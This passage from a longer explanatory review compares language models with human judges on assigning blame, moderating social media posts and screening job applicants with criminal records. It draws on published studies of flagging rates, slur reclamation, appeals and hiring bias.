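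The university example has another problem, because changing the partner's gender also turns a same-sex couple into a different-sex one. So Sharma and colleagues repeated the analysis on 6,855 posts that were not about romance. A female opponent still raised the odds of blame in all four models, but only by a factor of about 2 to 4. Part of the original effect may therefore reflect how models judge couples.

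The experiment had no human participants, so it can't show whether people would react the same way. *Intergroup Bias Predicts Expressions of Social Judgment and Empathy* (Hou, Daumé and Rudinger, 2026) cites a causal analysis by Betti and colleagues that found no gender bias in the forum's verdicts. If that is right, the models did not simply copy this preference from the forum.

### How good the human verdicts are

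Hou and colleagues found that a verdict depends partly on who votes. They analysed 126,716 comments by people who had given their gender and age in their own posts. Commenters were 3.2 percentage points more likely to excuse a narrator of their own gender. The difference rose to 5.4 points when the narrator and opponent were of different genders, and disappeared when they were of the same gender. This resembles the advantage that Wu's simulated jurors gave to defendants with a similar background, though the jurors' instructions had hinted at it.

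Nobody selects these voters to represent the public. Sachdeva and van Nuenen assume that they resemble Reddit's users, who are mostly young, educated and male. In Hou and colleagues' data, the median age was 26, which supports the assumption about youth, but women wrote 81% of the comments. If commenters favour their own gender and most of them are women, the forum should favour women overall, which is hard to reconcile with Betti and colleagues' finding. However, people who state their gender and age may not be typical commenters. In the 2025 version of their paper, Cheng and colleagues add that the human answers they used probably reflect American norms.

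Voters also hear only the narrator's side, and people who feel wronged are more likely to post than people who know they behaved badly. That helps explain why Redditors excuse three-quarters of narrators. Models read the same accounts, so comparing them with Redditors is fair, but agreement with Redditors doesn't show that a model could work out what happened. In a real dispute, asking what the other person would say might help most.

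A model may also have seen the posts and their verdicts in training. To reduce this risk, Sachdeva and van Nuenen chose posts that were probably too recent for their seven models to have seen, and they avoided newer models. Memorised verdicts would make a model more likely to agree with the forum. They therefore can't explain why models excused half of the narrators whom the forum had blamed, but they could make a model look like a better judge than it is.

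The official verdict also doesn't show how divided the commenters were. Chen, Shin and colleagues (2026), in *Controversy and Group Certainty Jointly Shape Everyday Moral Judgments*, measured this in 135 posts with a total of 54,827 verdicts. They defined controversy as the share of commenters on the smaller side, from 0 (everyone agrees) to 0.5 (an even split). Group certainty is the share of commenters on each side who sounded sure of their verdict. When the larger side had more than about 70% of the verdicts, it was usually also the more certain side. Nearer an even split, either side could be more certain. The researchers deliberately chose many divided posts, so their sample doesn't show how common such splits are.

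They then asked 2,159 people to judge two of these conflicts each, showed some of them how Redditors had divided, and asked everyone again. Judgments weakened, meaning that the person changed the verdict or became less confident, in 5.3% of cases without that information and 15.9% with it. People who learned that they were in the minority weakened their judgments in 27.3% of cases, compared with 7.9% for those in the majority. When people saw both the split and how certain each side was, they were less likely to weaken their judgments if those who agreed with them sounded sure.

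These participants saw only numbers, without any arguments. Forum commenters can read each other's comments, so their verdicts are unlikely to be independent, and an early majority may attract more support. Chen and colleagues counted comments instead of Reddit's votes partly because votes tend to go to the answer that is already leading.

The division among voters also affects how to read the finding that models excused 51% of the narrators whom the forum had blamed. Cheng and colleagues compared that figure with a human rate of 0%, which is true of the official verdicts by definition but not of individual commenters. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 95% of commenters blamed the narrator in half of the posts and 55% did in the other half. A commenter picked at random would then excuse the narrator 25% of the time. The models would still be about twice as lenient as that commenter. Their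 leniency would be ordinary disagreement if they mostly excused narrators whom 45% of commenters also excused, but much harder to defend if they often excused those whom 95% blamed.

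## Content moderation

A moderator who finds a slur in a post has to decide whether to remove the post and, often, whether to penalise its author with a strike (a recorded violation), a suspension or a ban. Removal depends mostly on the content, while the penalty depends on things the post may not show, such as whether the author meant harm, has broken the rules before or has apologised. Either decision can be appealed.

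*AppealMod* (2023), a study of ban appeals on Reddit, describes a user whom moderators banned for misspelling a homophobic slur to get it past a filter. The filter checked only for the word, but the moderators also judged the user's intent. The misspelling was good evidence of intent, because someone who disguises a word probably knows that the rules forbid it.

### A quoted slur and an earlier strike

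Suppose a woman receives an abusive message containing a slur and posts it in full, adding "People still send this." A year ago she got a strike for insulting another user. She apologised to him and has broken no rules since.

The moderator first has to decide whether quoting the slur breaks a rule, and the findings on intent are the most relevant to that decision. The poster knows that the word may upset some readers, but that is a side effect of exposing the abuse. Several fine-tuned models rated harmful side effects as more intentional than people did, so a model might classify her post as an attack when people would consider it a complaint. It might also respond to the slur and ignore her comment, much as models misjudged the honest marathon runner.

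Her earlier strike should hardly matter at this stage, because a poster's record doesn't turn a quotation into an attack. But a model may be given that record anyway. An example prompt in *Scaling Reinforcement Learning for Content Moderation with Large Language Models* (2025) includes the account's name, biography, follower count and recent posts, although the model only has to decide whether the new post violates the policy.

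If the platform bans the slur even in quotations, the user who quoted it broke the rule, but a model still has to judge how much she is to blame. Her earlier strike was for an insult, so it doesn't show that she knew the rule about quotations. In the kidney experiments, models gave a lot of weight to what patients could have known, and they might be lenient with her for the same reason.

The penalty is harder to predict. Models often refused to base a penalty on blame in the kidney cases, but they readily punished cheats in games. If the policy prescribes a suspension for a second strike, a model that follows rules as strictly as some did in the court experiments might suspend her regardless of what she says.

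If she appeals, a model might excuse her because she is the one telling the story. It might also treat "I'm sorry" as a confession, as some simulated jurors did, which would weaken her real defence that she was condemning the slur. Her year without a violation is better evidence of reform than anything she writes in the appeal, but the model can consider it only if the platform provides her record.

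### How much models flag

Research on models as moderators mostly covers the first of these steps. *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?* (Majumdar, Paul and colleagues, 2026) introduces ModerationBench, a test built from 4,000 posts on the social network Bluesky. A quarter of the posts were a random sample. The rest were posts that Bluesky had labelled as harmful, similar posts that it had not labelled, and posts by trusted organisations. Two of the researchers judged every post against Bluesky's categories, such as threats, rudeness and nudity, and a third settled most disagreements. A flag in this test means that a post needs a label. It does not always mean that the post should be removed or the user penalised, because Bluesky allows some labelled material, including consensual adult content.

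The researchers tested the models with three versions of the policy. The bare-labels version gave a one-sentence definition of each category. The rationale version added Bluesky's community guidelines, which set out the platform's principles and protect journalism and survivors' stories, among other things. The detailed-rules version listed what each category includes and excludes.

When given only bare labels, models flagged far more of the random posts than people did. Detailed rules reduced flagging in every model, by roughly half. The rationale reduced flagging in most models, but adding it to the detailed rules made some models flag slightly more than with the rules alone.

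The detailed rules probably work because their exceptions exclude innocent posts that fit the bare definitions. The bare definition of rudeness covers "crude language and disrespectful comments", which could include anyone who swears. The detailed version exempts swearing about a situation or for emphasis. Another exception keeps dark humour and exaggeration from counting as threats.

The human judges had agreed on similar exceptions before they started, such as political criticism and figurative talk of violence. Some of the over-flagging (marking content as a violation when human reviewers would leave it up) may therefore have come from missing information rather than a harsher standard. People given only the one-sentence definitions might have over-flagged too, though nobody tested this. The detailed rules were also partly a reconstruction, because Bluesky doesn't publish the ones its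 human moderators use.

The table shows results for the random posts when models had Bluesky's policy. Llama Guard and Shieldstral are specialised safety models. The Bluesky row covers the platform's existing automated and human moderation.

| Moderator | Posts flagged | Violations caught | Flags that were correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| People (the standard) | 2.4% | – | – |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 2.9% | 67% | 55% |
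| Qwen3.5 | 3.4% | 62% | 44% |
| Gemma 4 | 3.8% | 67% | 42% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 4.5% | 58% | 31% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 6.7% | 83% | 30% |
| Llama Guard 4 | 7.5% | 50% | 16% |
| Mistral Small 3.2 | 9.7% | 88% | 22% |
| Shieldstral | 34.2% | 96% | 7% |
| Bluesky | 0.3% | 12% | 100% |

The flagging rates for the first four models follow from the other columns:

share flagged = share that violates the policy × share of violations caught / share of flags that were correct

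For Gemini, that is 2.4% × 0.67 / 0.55, or about 2.9%. The paper also gives the share of violating posts as 2.7%, but 2.4% (24 posts) fits its other results better.

GPT-5.6 flagged nearly twice as many posts as people did but still missed 10 of the 24 violations. Gemini flagged about as many posts as people did, but 13 of its 29 flags were wrong and it missed eight violations. A model can therefore be about as severe as people overall and still often disagree with them about which posts are violations. With only 24 violations, one post changes the share caught by about four percentage points, so the differences among the first four models in how many they catch may be due to chance.

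The instructions can matter more than the choice of model. Llama 4 flagged 6.7% of the random posts when it had the written policy. It flagged 23.1% when it had only the labels and typical examples of past violations, and 49.2% when the examples were chosen to resemble each post. The harmless examples came from organisations such as universities and news outlets, which rarely swear, so the model may not have learned from them that crude language can be innocent. The researchers also split each of these decisions into three and flagged a post if the model found a violation in any of them, which gave it more chances to make a mistake.

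### Experts on Mastodon

La Cava and Tagarelli (2024), in *Safeguarding Decentralized Social Media*, had six small models score 50,800 posts from Mastodon, a network of independently run servers that set their own rules. The scores ran from 0 (totally non-compliant) to 5 (totally compliant). Thirty experts, including people who run servers, then reviewed 30 of the posts, choosing the best of the six models' assessments for each post and rating that assessment.

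The experts were mostly favourable, but their most common complaint was about severity. Some found the models too harsh in certain cases, while others thought a few scores were slightly too high. They also wanted the models to recognise sarcasm better. The study doesn't report how many experts complained. The experts rated only the assessments they had chosen as the best, so their ratings overstate the quality of the models' average assessment.

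Mastodon servers with longer rules did not receive noticeably higher or lower scores. This is compatible with ModerationBench, which varied how much of a single policy models were given for the same posts, because a server's long rules may be a list of prohibitions with no exceptions.

La Cava and Tagarelli give an example of a model they consider too lenient. A user wrote that they would support "a slut for President" because they chose candidates by their values and work, and added that people should sleep with as many consenting adults as they liked. The model found no violation, while the others objected to sexist language. But the user was rejecting the idea that a woman's sex life counts against her, so the lenient model may have understood the post better than the others.

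### What models miss

A model that reacts to a slur itself rather than to how it is used can be too harsh on some posts and too lenient on others. Chance and Chang (2026), in *Policy Over Purpose*, tested eight language-model systems on 300 posts, each containing one of three slurs. Members of the targeted communities had classified each use as derogatory or reclaimed (used by group members with pride or affection). They classified about 59% as reclaimed.

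WildGuard, a model designed to screen conversations with chatbots, flagged every reclaimed use of a slur. OpenAI's moderation system gave high scores for hate or harassment to many reclaimed uses, but scores near zero for hate to many derogatory uses of a misogynistic slur. For a slur against Black people, nearly every system agreed with the community's judgments no more often than chance.

The comparison is somewhat unfair to the models, because the annotators were told to assume that the author belonged to the group, which the text alone may not reveal. Most of the systems are also old. Still, a moderator on a real platform would often not know who the author is.

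Explaining the difference between reclaimed and derogatory uses of slurs helped some models and made others worse. When Chance and Chang added a sentence to the policy for Google's ShieldGemma saying that reclaimed slurs are not violations, the model's average estimated probability of a violation fell by 0.13 for reclaimed uses and 0.06 for derogatory ones. This made it less likely to silence people unfairly but more likely to miss real abuse.

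The woman who quoted a slur faces a similar risk. Dai, Lurie and colleagues (2025), in *Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues*, cite earlier research in which members of marginalised groups reported that platforms had removed their posts discussing hate speech but left the hate speech up.

Models can also miss contempt expressed without a slur. In *Towards Safer AI Moderation*, Machlovi, Saleki and colleagues (2025) describe a post that said a woman had parked "masterfully" and called this a first. Human annotators had labelled it sexist, but ShieldGemma and Llama Guard passed it as safe. But some apparent misses may be annotator errors. The paper also includes a post about eating yellow snow as a child, which annotators had labelled offensive and most of the models had not.

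Identifying which rule a comment broke is harder still. In *PluRule*, Kachwala, Truong and colleagues collected 13,371 violations from 1,989 Reddit communities and asked models which of a community's rules, if any, a comment had broken. GPT-5.2 did only slightly better than a trivial baseline, even with extended reasoning. This matters for penalties because people need to know which rule they broke to contest a strike properly or apologise sincerely.

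### Apologies and appeals

Wikipedia offers some evidence of how human moderators respond to remorse, because it publishes its blocks and the discussions about them. Its policy allows a moderator to shorten a block if the user accepts responsibility and convincingly promises not to reoffend. *Trajectories of Blocked Community Members* (Chang and Danescu-Niculescu-Mizil, 2019) studied 6,026 established users after their first block. Those who apologised were more likely to have the block lifted and less likely to be blocked again.

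The longer blocks did not reduce reoffending, but they drove people away. Of users blocked for more than a day, 30% left within a month, compared with 24% of those with shorter blocks. Leniency towards apologetic users may therefore do a community little harm, although the study can't show that apologising or being forgiven changed anyone's behaviour. People who apologise may already be less inclined to reoffend. The software that detected apologies was also crude, and counted "forgive me if claims of lawyers are met with skepticism" as an apology.

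There appears to be no published test of whether language models would make similar decisions about penalties, appeals or reinstatement after an apology. *Large Language Models in the Abuse Detection Pipeline* (2026), a survey of the field, describes models that summarise evidence and write justifications during appeals, which is different from deciding them. The Oversight Board's *Respecting Human Rights When Using LLMs in Content Moderation* (2026) announces research to develop guidance for platforms.

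Companies differ in whether people or AI review appeals. Bluesky states in its transparency report for 2025 that people review all appeals. Constantin (2026) reports in *Meta's AI moderation is wrongly banning accounts* that AI at Meta has deleted accounts by mistake and often handles the appeals too. SmarterArticles' *A Chatbot Is Not an Appeal* (2026) relays Canadian press reports about a Toronto woman who lost a 20-year-old Facebook account. Meta closed her appeal within minutes and never told her which rule she had broken. Such cases don't show how often these mistakes happen or whether a language model made the decision.

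The evidence on how models flag posts doesn't show how they would treat people who appeal, because a model could be strict about posts and lenient on appeals, or the reverse. Researchers could test this directly with Wikipedia's public records by having models judge real appeals with and without the apology, then comparing the results with what moderators decided.

### Who should decide

The case for model moderators is strongest for posts. Judging all 4,000 posts in ModerationBench with the full policy cost about $41 with Gemini, or roughly a cent each. Models also spare people from viewing disturbing material, which Dai and colleagues note has harmed human moderators. *Supporting Human Raters with the Detection of Harmful Content* (Thomas, Kelley and colleagues, 2024) describes a pilot at Google that used a model to clear harmless posts from a review queue. The model could handle 41.5%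 of the queue while catching 95.1% of the violations.

In a separate test, the same researchers found that models agreed with Google's human reviewers on about 90% of comments. Half of the comments in each comparison were violations, a much higher share than on a real platform. If 24 in 1,000 posts break the rules and a model correctly classifies 90% of both violating and acceptable posts, it will flag about 22 violations and wrongly flag about 98 acceptable posts.

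Meta says its newer AI systems make 13% fewer mistakes than people and find 10% more violations. *Meta's Content Moderation Said to Be Severely Broken* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) relays complaints from Meta employees that the systems miss nuance, especially in languages other than English, and remove posts they shouldn't. Both accounts could be true if the systems do better on common cases and worse on unusual ones.

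High consistency can be misleading when few posts break the rules. In ModerationBench, Gemma 4 and Qwen3.5 each gave the same verdict on 95% to 96% of the random posts regardless of how much of the policy they received. Their verdicts changed on the other 4% to 5%, which is about twice the share of posts that broke the rules. The two models also disagreed about a post that called for punching Nazis, which Gemma treated as a threat and Qwen as a political opinion.

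Penalties call for more caution because small errors add up. Gemini wrongly flagged about 1.3% of the innocent posts in the random sample. If a platform gave a strike for every flag and banned people after three, someone who wrote 100 innocent posts would have about a 15% chance of being banned, assuming the errors were independent. At GPT-5.6's rate of 3.2%, the chance would be about 62%. Real errors are unlikely to be independent, since a model that misreads one reclaimed slur will probably misread the next. The bans would therefore fall mostly on people whose way of speaking the model misunderstands.

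A person reviewing a penalty can look for such a pattern, ask what the author meant and check whether their behaviour has changed. Thomas and colleagues recommend against sending appeals back to the model that made the original decision. They also found that human reviewers caught more violations and made fewer false accusations when a model highlighted relevant passages, but they warn that this help could bias reviewers towards agreeing with the model. Reviewers could reduce that risk by reaching their own view before seeing the model's, though this would save less time.

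## Hiring people with a criminal record

Nearly one in three American adults, about 80 million people, have some kind of criminal record, according to *Criminal Justice and Employment Discrimination* (2026). Suppose one of them stole stock from a warehouse four years ago, was convicted, served his sentence and now applies to work at another warehouse. If the manager turns him down, the reason may be blame for the past theft or the risk that he will steal again, and an outsider can't tell which from the refusal alone.

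### What changes an employer's mind

Cullen, Dobbie and Hoffman (2022), in *Increasing the Demand for Workers with a Criminal Record*, worked with an American staffing platform where businesses post short-term, mostly entry-level jobs. The platform's background check had been screening out up to 30% of potential workers. In spring 2020, the platform asked managers whether they would let people with a record take the jobs they posted, and told them truthfully that their answers could determine who was able to accept those jobs in future. That makes the answers more trustworthy than those in an ordinary survey, where people can sound generous without consequences. Replies came from 1,095 managers at 913 businesses.

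| Condition | Businesses willing to accept people with a record |
|---|---|
| No conditions | 39% |
| Insurance for up to $5,000 of damage | 51% |
| Worker has done one job well on the platform | 50% |
| No arrest or conviction in the past year | 60% |
| No arrest or conviction in the past seven years | 80% |
| Platform pays the whole wage | 54% |
| Job is hard to fill | 68% |

Except for the wages row, these figures come from the 234 managers who had no wage subsidy. Results for most conditions were similar in the full sample, but the increase for seven clean years was smaller (28 percentage points instead of 41).

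The result for insurance is the most revealing, because insurance does nothing to make a worker less guilty or more reformed. Managers who changed their minds because of it must have been worried about losses. Cullen and colleagues describe the decision with a simple formula:

expected profit = y − w − b × max(k − I, 0)

Here y is the value of the person's work, w is the wage, b is the probability that the person causes a costly incident, k is the cost of the incident and I is the amount insurance covers. The formula has no term for blame. The manager accepts the worker if the expected profit is higher than the value of leaving the place open for someone else.

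The formula also gives a rough idea of the risk managers perceived. The $5,000 insurance increased willingness to hire about as much as an 80% wage subsidy would have. At the platform's median pay of $15 an hour, 80% of the wage for an eight-hour day is $96. For a manager who cares only about average profit, the insurance is worth that much if the probability of a loss of at least $5,000 is 96/5,000, or about 1.9% per day. That would mean a serious incident roughly every 50 working days. Managers may have been unusually averse to risk, or may have misjudged how people with records behave.

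Managers expected people with criminal records to earn lower ratings on their first job than they did. Some people with records had finished that job before their background check came back, and 87% of those jobs earned the top rating, compared with 86% for everyone else. Learning the true figure made managers about 6 percentage points more willing to accept people with records, though good ratings on a first job don't show how someone will do over a year.

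Risk may not explain every refusal. Almost half of the businesses still refused when the platform offered to pay the whole wage, and insurance for up to $5 million raised willingness only to about 55%. Some of those managers may have thought that people with records don't deserve the work. Others may have feared harm that money can't make up for, such as an assault on a customer. While 51% would accept someone with a drug misdemeanour, only 6% would accept someone with a violent felony. A violent felony is both more blameworthy and more alarming, so this difference doesn't separate the two motives either.

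Only about 14% of the managers the platform emailed completed the questions. The email didn't mention criminal records, so sympathy is unlikely to have affected who opened it. A bigger weakness is that the same managers answered first without conditions and then with them. Some who had just refused may have felt they ought to accept a reasonable offer.

### Why time matters

A clean period had the largest effect of any single condition the platform could impose. Managers had good reason to care about it, because reoffending is most likely in the first two years after prison. The risk would fall with time even if nobody changed.

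Suppose, with invented numbers, that 1,000 people leave prison. Half have a 40% chance of reoffending each year and half have a 5% chance, and these chances never change. In the first year, 22.5% of the group reoffend. By the end of the third year, most of the high-risk people have reoffended, and the remaining people have an average 12% chance of reoffending in the next year. After seven years, the figure is about 6%. It falls because more of the remaining people are those who were low-risk from the start, not because anyone has reformed.

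An employer can therefore give weight to four clean years without deciding whether the man from the warehouse is sorry or has become a better person. Those years are much harder to fake than a letter. Someone who left prison last month doesn't have them yet, so he needs another way to show that he is not a typical case.

### Rules that require a closer look

By 2022, 35 states and more than 150 cities and counties had adopted "Ban the Box" policies, which delay questions about criminal records until later in the hiring process. *It's a start* (Denver, Brunson and Navarro, 2026) concludes from earlier research that these policies have mostly done little for employment in private companies, and that some studies found harm to Black men. A likely reason for the harm is that employers who can't see whether applicants have a record guess based on their race.

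Another approach is individualised assessment, which the US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission recommended in 2012 in place of blanket bans. The employer tells the applicant that his record may rule him out and lets him respond. It then considers the offence, the job and the wider circumstances. The man from the warehouse could send a reference from a later employer, proof that he completed a training programme, or a certificate of rehabilitation, which some states issue to people who have met certain conditions since their offence.

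Denver and colleagues interviewed 97 people in the Boston area who had been in prison. Most said they could easily provide a recommendation letter or a list of accomplishments, but few had ever had the chance to give one to an employer. Evidence of reform can also reveal a record before the employer is allowed to ask about it. For example, if an applicant earned a qualification in prison, the name of the institution on his résumé may disclose his conviction.

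Employers seem to value evidence of good past work. Cullen and colleagues cite a 2018 survey by Hunt and colleagues in which 107 businesses reported being more willing to hire people with records who had a certificate validating their past performance at work. The businesses risked nothing by saying so, but the effect of one good job on the staffing platform is consistent with their answers. But a certificate of rehabilitation makes a broader claim about a person than a record of good work does, so these results don't show how much weight employers would give one.

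It is less clear that evidence of rehabilitation predicts how people will behave. *Criminal Records, Positive Credentials and Recidivism* (Denver, 2020) examined just over 1,000 background checks for health care jobs. All the applicants had initially been refused clearance and had contested the refusal with evidence of rehabilitation. Applicants who had recommendations from past employers or had completed programmes were more likely to get clearance, but no type of evidence was associated with less reoffending.

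One explanation is that contesting a refusal takes persistence, and persistent people may already be low-risk. References would then do little to distinguish among them, even if they help predict risk among applicants in general. A study of this size could also miss a modest effect. But if Denver's finding holds more widely, a model could agree perfectly with human reviewers and still reward evidence that does little to predict risk, so agreement alone would not show that the model judges risk well.

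### What résumé studies show about models

No published experiment appears to have given language models job applicants with a criminal record, with and without evidence of reform. The closest is *Identifying Features Associated with Bias Against 93 Stigmatized Groups in Language Models* (Gueorguieva and Caliskan, 2025), which asked three small models for advice about people with various stigmatised characteristics in 37 situations, such as whether to hire someone after an interview. The models gave the answer the test counts as biased in 60% of cases involving the "threatening" group, which includes people with a criminal record. For groups defined by characteristics such as old age or ethnicity, the figure was 11%.

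The 60% covers every stigma in the threatening group and every situation, so the figure for hiring people with a record could be much higher or lower. The prompts also gave no details of the offence, its date or the person's qualifications. Refusing to hire somebody on so little information may be prejudice, but many managers might also refuse, and Gueorguieva and Caliskan didn't ask any.

Researchers know much more about how models respond to an applicant's race and sex. In *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026) gave 14 models pairs of applications for real job postings. The applications in each pair were identical except that one had a typically Black name and the other a typically White name. GPT-3.5, from 2023, called back applicants with White names 2.1 percentage points more often, a slightly larger gap than the 1.6 points in a field experiment with large American employers.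 Every model from 2024 or later either showed no significant gap or favoured Black names, by up to 3 points. OpenAI's GPT-5.4-mini, from 2026, showed no significant gap by race or sex.

*AI Alignment Amplifies the Role of Race, Gender, and Disability* (Wang, Shen and Thaler, 2026) reports a similar reversal with 29 models and 177 occupations. The table shows how often fine-tuned models chose applicants from each group and how often human employers responded to them in earlier field experiments, both relative to otherwise equal applicants.

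| Applicant | Human employers | Fine-tuned models |
|---|---|---|
| Black rather than White | 32% less often | 9% more often |
| Female rather than male | 4% more often | 13% more often |
| Disabled rather than not disabled | 41% less often | 6% less often |

Pretrained models showed much smaller differences, and Wang and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning amplifies them. But the pretrained models also hardly responded to the applicants' qualifications, so they may not have been judging the applicants in any meaningful sense. The same doubt applies to the pretrained models that didn't show the Knobe effect.

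None of this shows how a model would treat the man from the warehouse, because a model could treat Black and White applicants equally and still reject everyone with a conviction. Developers have trained models hard not to discriminate by race, and nobody is to blame for their race. But the man chose to steal, and most people think an employer may sometimes take a theft into account.

The direction of a bias can also depend on what the model has to decide. Most of the newer models that Gao and colleagues tested were more likely to call back women than men. But in *Before a Human Reads the Name* (Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues, 2026), five models, most of them older, estimated salaries for 2,484 résumés, and all five gave the male version of a résumé a higher average salary, by 1% to 3%. Part of the gap came from wording, because the male versions used words like "decisive" and the female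 versions used words like "empathetic". A model might likewise agree to interview someone with a conviction but suggest a lower salary.

Another group of studies tests whether models can rank applicants correctly. *Measuring Validity in LLM-based Resume Screening* (Castleman, Shen and colleagues, 2026) used generated pairs of résumés in which one applicant had all the other's relevant qualifications plus one to three more. With three extra qualifications, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4 chose the better applicant 98% to 99% of the time. With only one, GPT-5 did so 83% to 90% of the time and Claude 87% to 93%. Most of their errors were failures to choose either applicant. All the models could decline to choose between equally qualified applicants, but many picked one anyway, sometimes for invented reasons such as better formatting.

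Evidence of reform may be a single line of an application, so a model that misses one extra qualification in ten might miss that too. A conviction is also harder to assess than anything in those résumés, because its relevance changes over time. Castleman and colleagues treat each fact as either relevant to the job or not, but a recent theft is relevant to warehouse work and becomes less so every year.

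### Reform might help and an apology might hurt

Earlier experiments give reasons to expect either result. Models gave patients credit for quitting a harmful habit, and they were much less willing than people to let past conduct decide who got a kidney. If they judged applicants the same way, the man from the warehouse would do better with a model than with many managers. But those vignettes stated that the patient was unlikely to relapse, whereas an employer's main worry is that the applicant will reoffend. The patients had also mostly harmed themselves, while the man stole from an employer.

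Some simulated jurors treated remorse as an admission of guilt. This is less of a risk for an applicant with a conviction, because the court has already found him guilty. His letter could still hurt him by drawing attention to the theft or adding details missing from the background check, such as that he had been stealing for months before anyone noticed. A model might also follow an employer's rule against recent convictions so strictly that neither his letter nor his references make any difference.

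A paired-application test like the one Gao and colleagues used for names could settle the matter. Researchers would write several versions of an application for a real job, differing only in the conviction and what accompanies it. The percentages here are invented, and show how often a model and a group of hiring managers might invite the applicant to an interview.

| Version of the application | Model | Managers |
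|---|---|---|
| No conviction, ordinary cover letter | 60% | 60% |
| Conviction, ordinary cover letter | 40% | 25% |
| Conviction, letter expressing remorse | 34% | 30% |
| Conviction, ordinary letter and proof of reform | 55% | 35% |

In this example, the conviction lowers the applicant's chances by 20 percentage points with the model and 35 with the managers. Proof of reform raises them by 15 points with the model and 10 with the managers. Expressing remorse lowers them by 6 points with the model but raises them by 5 with the managers. With a conviction, he would still do better with the model than with the managers in every version, even when he expresses remorse, so a study that tested only the effect of remorse would make the model look harsher than it is.

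The letters would have to be the same length and contain the same facts about the theft, so that they differ only in whether the applicant expresses remorse. Work history would also need to match, including any gap left by prison. Wang and colleagues found that fine-tuned models treated female, Black and disabled applicants less favourably when work experience was missing, so if the gaps didn't match, a model's reaction to them could easily be mistaken for a reaction to the conviction.

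Researchers would also need several wordings of each version, because a difference in results between two letters means little unless it is larger than the difference between two wordings of the same letter. *Competence-Preserving Resume Perturbations Expose Presentation Sensitivity in LLM Screening* (2026) found that even the most accurate open-weight models it tested reversed a large share of their decisions when a résumé was reworded without changing the applicant's competence.

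The test would need many pairs, because most of them provide no information about the gap. In the test of names, GPT-3.5 gave both applicants the same answer in about 94% of the 24,024 pairs. Only the White applicant got a callback in 953 pairs, and only the Black applicant did in 443. The difference of 510 pairs accounts for the whole gap of 2.1 percentage points. Applications that are not obviously strong or weak would produce more pairs in which the two applicants get different answers.

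Researchers could investigate why a model reacted as it did by asking it, in separate conversations, how much the man is to blame for the theft and how likely he is to steal again. If the apology left the blame unchanged but increased the estimated risk, the model would be treating the apology as a warning sign. Varying the date of the theft and the type of job would show whether the model gives proper weight to how long ago the theft happened and how relevant it is to the job. Managers whose answers affect real vacancies, like those on the staffing platform, would be a better human comparison than people imagining that they run a business.

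### Records that outlast the sentence

Even a model that gives proper credit for reform can do so only if it receives the evidence. Fenwick, Jurcys and Porsdam-Mann (2026) argue in *The Imperishable Record, Forgiveness, & the Future of Criminal Justice* that digital records make this difficult. After a sentence ends, the record of the crime remains easy to find, copy and use in new decisions, and each decision can create more data. If one employer rejects the man from the warehouse, the gap in his work history grows, and the next employer may count that against him.

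Fenwick and colleagues borrow Hegel's idea of the "hard heart", a judge who refuses to accept that a wrongdoer who has confessed is anything more than his wrong. Such a judge reasons, "This is what you did, therefore this is what you are." They also draw on Hannah Arendt's worry that, without forgiveness, a single irreversible act would determine everything that happens to a person afterwards. They think a system that keeps using old records can both judge people as the hard heart does and let one act determine their future. It is also unfair to the person, because institutions require him to change but don't notice when he does.

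They want to limit how much weight an old record can have, without deleting it. They also want a right to a new assessment when someone has changed, a right to have conclusions drawn from the record reconsidered, and dates after which it can no longer be used in certain decisions.

The best reply is that an employer who looks at a record may not be condemning anyone. A care home that turns down someone who recently stole from patients is protecting its residents, who would be harmed if it guessed wrong. The residents have no duty to take that risk to give the applicant a fresh start. Fenwick and colleagues largely accept this, and write that some conduct may stay relevant for a long time when a decision involves a closely related risk.

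This reply is convincing for recent and related offences but much weaker for old ones, since the risk it relies on falls with time. Most managers on the staffing platform seem to have agreed, as about 80% of those without a subsidy would accept people who had stayed out of trouble for seven years. The harder cases are in between, such as someone who committed a theft four years ago and is applying for a job handling stock. The employer needs to know how likely another theft is, and can't work that out from the record or from a principle of forgiveness.

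Time limits on considering old convictions might be easier to apply to a model than to a manager. A manager who has read about an old conviction can't forget it on request, but an employer can remove convictions older than the limit before giving the application to a model. That works only if nothing else in the file, such as a qualification from a prison, reveals the conviction.

A right to a new assessment would be harder to secure if the reviewer sees the model's recommendation first. The University of Washington's *People mirror AI systems' hiring biases, study finds* (2025) describes an experiment in which 528 people chose job candidates with advice from simulated language models and tended to adopt the models' biases. If the model has marked the man from the warehouse as a risk, the reviewer may be inclined to agree with it before reading his references.
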